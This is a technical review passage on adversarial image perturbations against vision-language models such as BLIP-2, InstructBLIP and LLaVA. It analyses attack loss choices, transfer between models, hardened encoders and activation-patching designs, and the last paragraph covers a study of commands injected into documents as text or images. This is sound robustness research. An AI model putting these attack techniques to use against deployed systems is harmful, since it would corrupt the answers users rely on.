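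$$g_q(f(x+\delta)) - g_q(f(x)) \;\approx\; G_q\,F\,\delta ,$$

where $F$ describes how strongly the features respond to the pixels and $G_q$ how strongly the answer responds to the features. A successful attack shows that the combined effect is large. It doesn't show whether the encoder is fragile, which would make $F$ large, or whether the model combines image and question in a fragile way, which would make $G_q$ large.

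### Two designs with the same language models

If giving the question to the Q-Former confines the damage, InstructBLIP should resist attacks better than BLIP-2. Zhang and colleagues attacked four versions of each, using 25 random questions for the loss on the answer and ten for the loss on the Q-Former's output. These are the VQA scores:

| Model | Clean | Loss on the answer | Loss on the Q-Former's output |
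|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, OPT-2.7B | 45.64 | 34.56 | 19.15 |
| BLIP-2, OPT-6.7B | 48.26 | 15.25 | 19.49 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 62.05 | 29.39 | 32.28 |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.10 | 29.11 | 26.93 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.54 | 49.78 | 34.31 |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 73.02 | 48.57 | 34.32 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-7B | 78.00 | 54.53 | 44.85 |
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna-13B | 67.87 | 53.19 | 42.90 |

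Only the FlanT5 models allow a comparison with the language model held constant. After an attack with the Q-Former loss, InstructBLIP scores two points higher than BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL and seven points higher with FlanT5-XXL. This is no sign of protection, because InstructBLIP scores 11 to 12 points higher before the attack and loses more. With FlanT5-XL it loses 40.2 points, compared with 29.8 for BLIP-2, and with FlanT5-XXL it loses 38.7, compared with 35.2.

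Attacking the loss on the answer gives the opposite result. InstructBLIP's accuracy falls by about 25 points with either language model, while BLIP-2's falls by about 33. The confinement view predicts this, and the models' designs may explain why. BLIP-2's visual vectors are the same for every question, so damage done to them using a surrogate question remains when a user asks a different one. InstructBLIP's vectors change with the question, so some of the damage may not carry over. But InstructBLIP's advantage disappears when the attacker uses the Q-Former loss instead, so the result supports only the weak form of the confinement view.

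The table also suggests that the Q-Former's output is not the weakest point of every such model. On two BLIP-2 models, the loss on the answer lowered scores further than the Q-Former loss did, to 29.39 rather than 32.28 with FlanT5-XL and to 15.25 rather than 19.49 with OPT-6.7B. The FlanT5-XL difference is small, given that repeated runs on InstructBLIP vary by one or two points. On all four InstructBLIP models, the Q-Former loss lowered scores by 10 to 15 points more than the loss on the answer.

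Differences in training complicate the comparison. Dai and colleagues included VQA v2 in InstructBLIP's training data, whereas zero-shot BLIP-2 has no such training, and this affects how well each model can guess. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes a model trained on captioned pictures and a control version that received only blacked-out pictures. The control scored 26.2 on VQA v2, and 39.1 when its training included VQA v2 questions. If InstructBLIP gained a similar 13 points from familiarity with the questions, guessing alone could account for its higher scores under the Q-Former loss.

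Dai and colleagues also kept the language model and the image encoder fixed and trained only the Q-Former. Anything InstructBLIP learned about the usual answers in VQA v2 is therefore presumably stored in the Q-Former. Because the Q-Former receives the question, its output could contain a learned guess at the answer as well as visual information, and an attack on that output might destroy both.

A better comparison would use the InstructBLIP variants that Dai and colleagues trained without giving the Q-Former the instruction. These have the same encoder, language model and training data as the full model. They are somewhat less accurate (the FlanT5-XL variant scores 63.4 on ScienceQA, compared with 70.4 for the full model) but much closer to InstructBLIP than BLIP-2 is. Zhang and colleagues did not attack these variants.

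### How much of the remaining score needs an image

After the attack, the Vicuna-7B version of InstructBLIP still answers many yes-or-no questions correctly. The table compares its scores with those of models that Goyal and colleagues tested without images, which helps show how much visual evidence these answers require. The attacks use the Q-Former loss with ten random questions.

| | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
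|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 94.29 | 69.68 | 66.98 | 78.00 |
| Attack, 8/255 | 73.83 | 43.25 | 22.11 | 44.85 |
| Attack, 16/255 | 67.67 | 38.29 | 16.02 | 38.86 |
| Model that receives only the question | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 | 44.26 |
| Always answering "yes" | 61.20 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 25.98 |

The last two rows come from the official test set, so they differ slightly from the validation figures of 43.01 and 24.04.

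InstructBLIP still scores 74 on yes-or-no questions at 8/255, but a model can score 67 without any image. With the larger budget, the two scores are almost equal. Scores fall by 20 points on yes-or-no questions and 45 on open ones, but most of this difference comes from how easy the answers are to guess, so it is little evidence of whether some questions protect the visual evidence.

Measured against a model that never receives an image, the attack at 8/255 removed about 75% of the image's contribution on yes-or-no questions and 69% on number questions. On open questions it removed 113%, so the model did worse than that baseline. The overall scores of 44.85 and 44.26 suggest that the attack removed everything the image contributed, but this is partly because averaging offsets the smaller losses on yes-or-no and number questions with the larger loss on open questions.

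The baseline may also be too high for this test. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures with at least 50 questions. Only three questions per picture come from the original dataset, so at least 47 are counterpart questions, which workers added to balance the dataset. The most common answer is more often wrong for these questions.

Goyal and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of the effect. Their question-only model, trained on the older, unbalanced data, scored 48.21 on the 121,512 original validation questions and 41.40 on all 214,354. On the 92,842 counterparts alone, it must have scored about

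$$\frac{214{,}354 \times 41.40 - 121{,}512 \times 48.21}{92{,}842} \approx 32.5 .$$

A model trained on the balanced data would probably score higher than this, but lower than on the whole dataset. If the right baseline for the 50-question test is 32.5, the attack removed about 73% of the image's contribution rather than nearly all of it.

Asking InstructBLIP the same 1,600 questions without the picture would settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes this control for its 960 multiple-choice items. Without the image, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 51.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 88.4% to 54.3% for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers then repeated their analysis for each model, using only the items it missed without the image. An attack study could do the same to keep lucky guesses from hiding the attack's effect.

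Another solution is to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. If a model under attack still answered such questions correctly, it would almost certainly be using the image.

How researchers withhold the image also affects the results. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B text-only exam questions. It answered 39.8% correctly, compared with 53.9% for Vicuna, the language model it is built on. A second experiment used 4,500 examples from the original VQA dataset. Replacing each photograph with a written description lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 88.3% to 72.3%, but a new picture generated from that description raised it to 84.4%. The generated picture can't contain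 more reliable information about the photograph than the description did, so leaving out the visual vectors must itself lower accuracy. An attacked picture still supplies visual vectors, so a gray or unrelated picture is a fairer control than no picture.

An attack can lower a model's score below even a well-chosen control. Zhang and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner version of the Q-Former attack lowered the yes-or-no score of InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL from 91.31 to 18.41. Always answering "yes" would score about 61, so the model wasn't simply falling back on its language prior. It must have reversed many answers or replied with something other than "yes" or "no", but Zhang and colleagues don't report which. The same attack on the Vicuna-7B version left a yes-or-no score of 72.77. The two versions have the same image encoder and type of Q-Former, and the attack doesn't use the language model.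 The language model can therefore strongly affect how a corrupted visual input changes the answer.

### Perturbations that work on related models

Zhang and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the other seven models. Perturbations computed on other models lowered the InstructBLIP models' scores by 19 to 36 points. BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL scored 32.28 under the perturbations computed on it, but only 22.20 to 29.07 under the seven sets computed on other models. Access to a model's own gradients therefore doesn't guarantee the strongest attack.

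Perturbations computed on InstructBLIP had a much weaker effect on LLaVA-1.5, lowering its score from 78.32 to between 63.86 and 68.76, even with two standard techniques for improving transfer. The same contrast appeared in captioning, where the score for MiniGPT-4, which also has a Q-Former, fell from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0, while LLaVA's fell from 116.9 to between 79.9 and 86.5.

One explanation is that BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share a fault in the Q-Former, a module LLaVA lacks, but they also share an image encoder. Dai and colleagues built InstructBLIP from BLIP-2's trained Q-Formers and left the encoder unchanged. An altered image therefore produces the same damaged features in both model families, and some transfer would be likely even if the rest of the two models had nothing in common. LLaVA differs in both its encoder and its alignment module, so we can't tell from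 its resistance which difference matters.

Existing models could separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL on two image encoders. The two versions have the same language model and Q-Former design, and they score almost the same on VQA v2, at 62.3 and 63.0. If perturbations computed on one version failed on the other, the transfer between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP would more likely come from their shared encoder. If the perturbations worked well on both, a weakness in the shared design would become more plausible.

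### Whether BLIP-2 combines image and question earlier than LLaVA

Mittal and colleagues attribute differences between models to when each one combines image and text. They call BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP "fusion-based" models that integrate visual features early and deeply. In their account, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo add visual features late and use them as "auxiliary memory", so the image's influence fades as the model writes its reply. They conclude that targeted attacks are more feasible on the fusion-based models.

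This division doesn't match the models' designs. LLaVA and zero-shot BLIP-2 both first combine image and question inside the language model, and Mittal and colleagues themselves write elsewhere that LLaVA "passes visual features directly into the language model's context". Of these four models, only InstructBLIP combines image and question earlier. Unlike the other three, OpenFlamingo feeds visual features into its language model through additional cross-attention layers.

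The stage at which a model combines image and question doesn't predict the attack results either. Yang and colleagues' Contextual Injection Attack succeeded much more often on BLIP-2 than on LLaVA, although both combine them at the same stage. Its success rate on InstructBLIP, which combines them earlier, was close to the rate on LLaVA.

LLaVA is not generally resistant to targeted attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD against LLaVA-1.5 and forced a chosen caption in nearly 100% of cases, at both 4/255 and 8/255. They used only 25 photographs with three target captions each, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLaVA's design limits an attacker's control. If the image's influence fades during a long reply, this would matter little in VQA, where most answers are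 one or two words.

### Replacing the encoder with a hardened one

If the damage arises in the encoder, a more robust encoder should help whatever the question. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing its CLIP encoder with one of similar size that other researchers had trained on altered pictures paired with text. They then trained the rest of the model in the usual way. In another version, they also used adversarial training on the projector and language model, computing altered pictures during training and teaching the model to answer correctly despite them.

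The table gives average accuracy on four VQA datasets, with 500 pictures from each and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker knows the question. The ensemble attack first tries several accepted answers, then attacks the surviving examples again with more precise arithmetic.

| Version of LLaVA | Clean | Auto-PGD | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary encoder, adversarial training of the later parts | 36.5 | not given | 0 |
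| Hardened encoder | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Hardened encoder, adversarial training of the later parts | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the encoder, which helps on quite different kinds of question. Under the ensemble attack, accuracy rises from 0 to 26.6 on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and from 0 to 16.4 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture. This fits the visual-damage view, although dataset averages can't show whether every question about a given picture benefits.

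Hardening the encoder would bring the same improvement even if the fault lay in the later step that combines image and question. Any perturbation has to pass through the encoder, and a hardened encoder makes $F$ smaller in the product $G_q F\delta$. This reduces the effect on the answer even when a large $G_q$ is the real problem.

The failed version is more informative. Malik and colleagues in effect tried to make $G_q$ smaller while leaving the ordinary encoder in place, and the model remained completely vulnerable. They report that another group also found that adversarial training fails with an ordinary CLIP encoder. This suggests that the later parts of the model can't easily compensate for corrupted features. But accuracy on clean pictures also collapsed, so the training may have gone wrong.

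Malik and colleagues also put the hardened encoder into OpenFlamingo, which normally has the same encoder as LLaVA but feeds visual features into the language model through cross-attention. The hardened encoder again did better than the ordinary one on every task, this time measured by the average of clean and attacked scores. The benefit is therefore not specific to LLaVA's way of combining image and text.

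They found related evidence without retraining the model, by adding random noise to the attacked picture before the model processed it. The noise made the visual vectors more like those of the clean picture, raising cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, and brought LLaVA's accuracy from near zero to about the level of the hardened models. Some correct answers therefore return when the visual input becomes more like the original. The defence still helped against an attacker who expected noise, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't work against one with full knowledge of it.

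Changes to the prompt helped much less. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had restored most of LLaVA's captioning score under a weaker attack by placing a random string before the request. When Malik and colleagues tried this against the ensemble attack, it helped only marginally with the ordinary encoder. The earlier result is therefore poor evidence that changing the text protects a model against image perturbations.

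### Swapping internal states to locate the fault

*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) compares 500 clean pictures with altered versions that changed the model's answer, to measure how much the attack affects each part of the model. The visual vectors entering the language model changed by 5.7% of their length on average, and the language model's internal states at the text positions changed by 2.6%. The researchers infer that the perturbations act mainly on the visual representation. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, because the smaller change at the text positions still accompanied a different answer in all 500 cases.

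Activation patching tests causes more directly. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies selected internal states from one run into the other. For an attacked picture, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly about the clean picture and wrongly about the altered one, and record the internal states in both runs.
2. Run the model on the altered picture again, but replace the states of one component with those from the clean run.
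3. Measure how far this restores the right answer.
4. Reverse the swap by putting the altered states into the clean run, to find out whether they are enough to cause the error.
5. Repeat the swaps with many other questions about the same picture.

Let $D$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The share of the damage that a swap repairs is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{swapped}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{attacked}}} .$$

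Replacing the encoder's whole output would give everything after it the clean input, so $R$ would equal 1 wherever the fault lay. To locate the fault, the swaps have to separate processes that normally change together.

InstructBLIP's Q-Former is a suitable place to test whether an attack corrupts the visual evidence or misdirects the question-guided search for it. Each of the Q-Former's queries collects a weighted sum of the encoder's features, and the question can influence the weights. An experimenter could restore the clean weights while leaving the features corrupted. If the right answer returned, the attack would have worked mainly by misdirecting the search. Restoring the clean features while keeping the attacked weights would test whether the attack had corrupted the evidence itself. If restoring the features repaired the answers to nearly all questions and restoring the weights repaired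 few, that would be much stronger evidence of visual damage than success rates can provide.

In LLaVA, the question has no influence before the language model, so the swaps would be made there, layer by layer. Restoring the visual positions should help in the early layers and stop helping once the text positions have taken up the information. If that point or the image regions involved varied greatly between questions, the question would substantially affect how the damage spreads.

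No published study appears to have run this experiment on adversarially perturbed images. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) listed several studies that had used similar methods to trace causes inside VQA models, but called such work on multimodal models "relatively limited".

Methods for tracing where a model goes wrong already exist. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) describes swaps between runs on two different pictures, such as a puppy and a goat. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a common procedure for four model families, including LLaVA. The procedure adds enough random noise to the visual vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. Because this noise enters after the encoder, testing whether the encoder is at fault would require using an attacked picture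 instead.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to language models that change their answer when someone rewords a problem without changing its meaning. The researchers consider the failure localised if restoring the states in one layer usually brings back the right answer, and spread through the model if it seldom does. A similar comparison could show whether an image attack depends on a few components or on many small changes.

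In the closest experiment, from *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen model documents containing an inserted command, either as text or as an image of the text. They paired each document with a version in which a neutral description replaced the command, then swapped the model's internal states at that passage between the two versions, in both directions. They used 60 documents to find the layers where swaps were effective and another 131 to check the result. Swaps at two fairly early points changed whether the model carried out the command, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of random changes of the same size. The commands were readable text rather than faint pixel patterns, but researchers could apply the same method to clean and attacked versions of a photograph, asking several questions about each pair.
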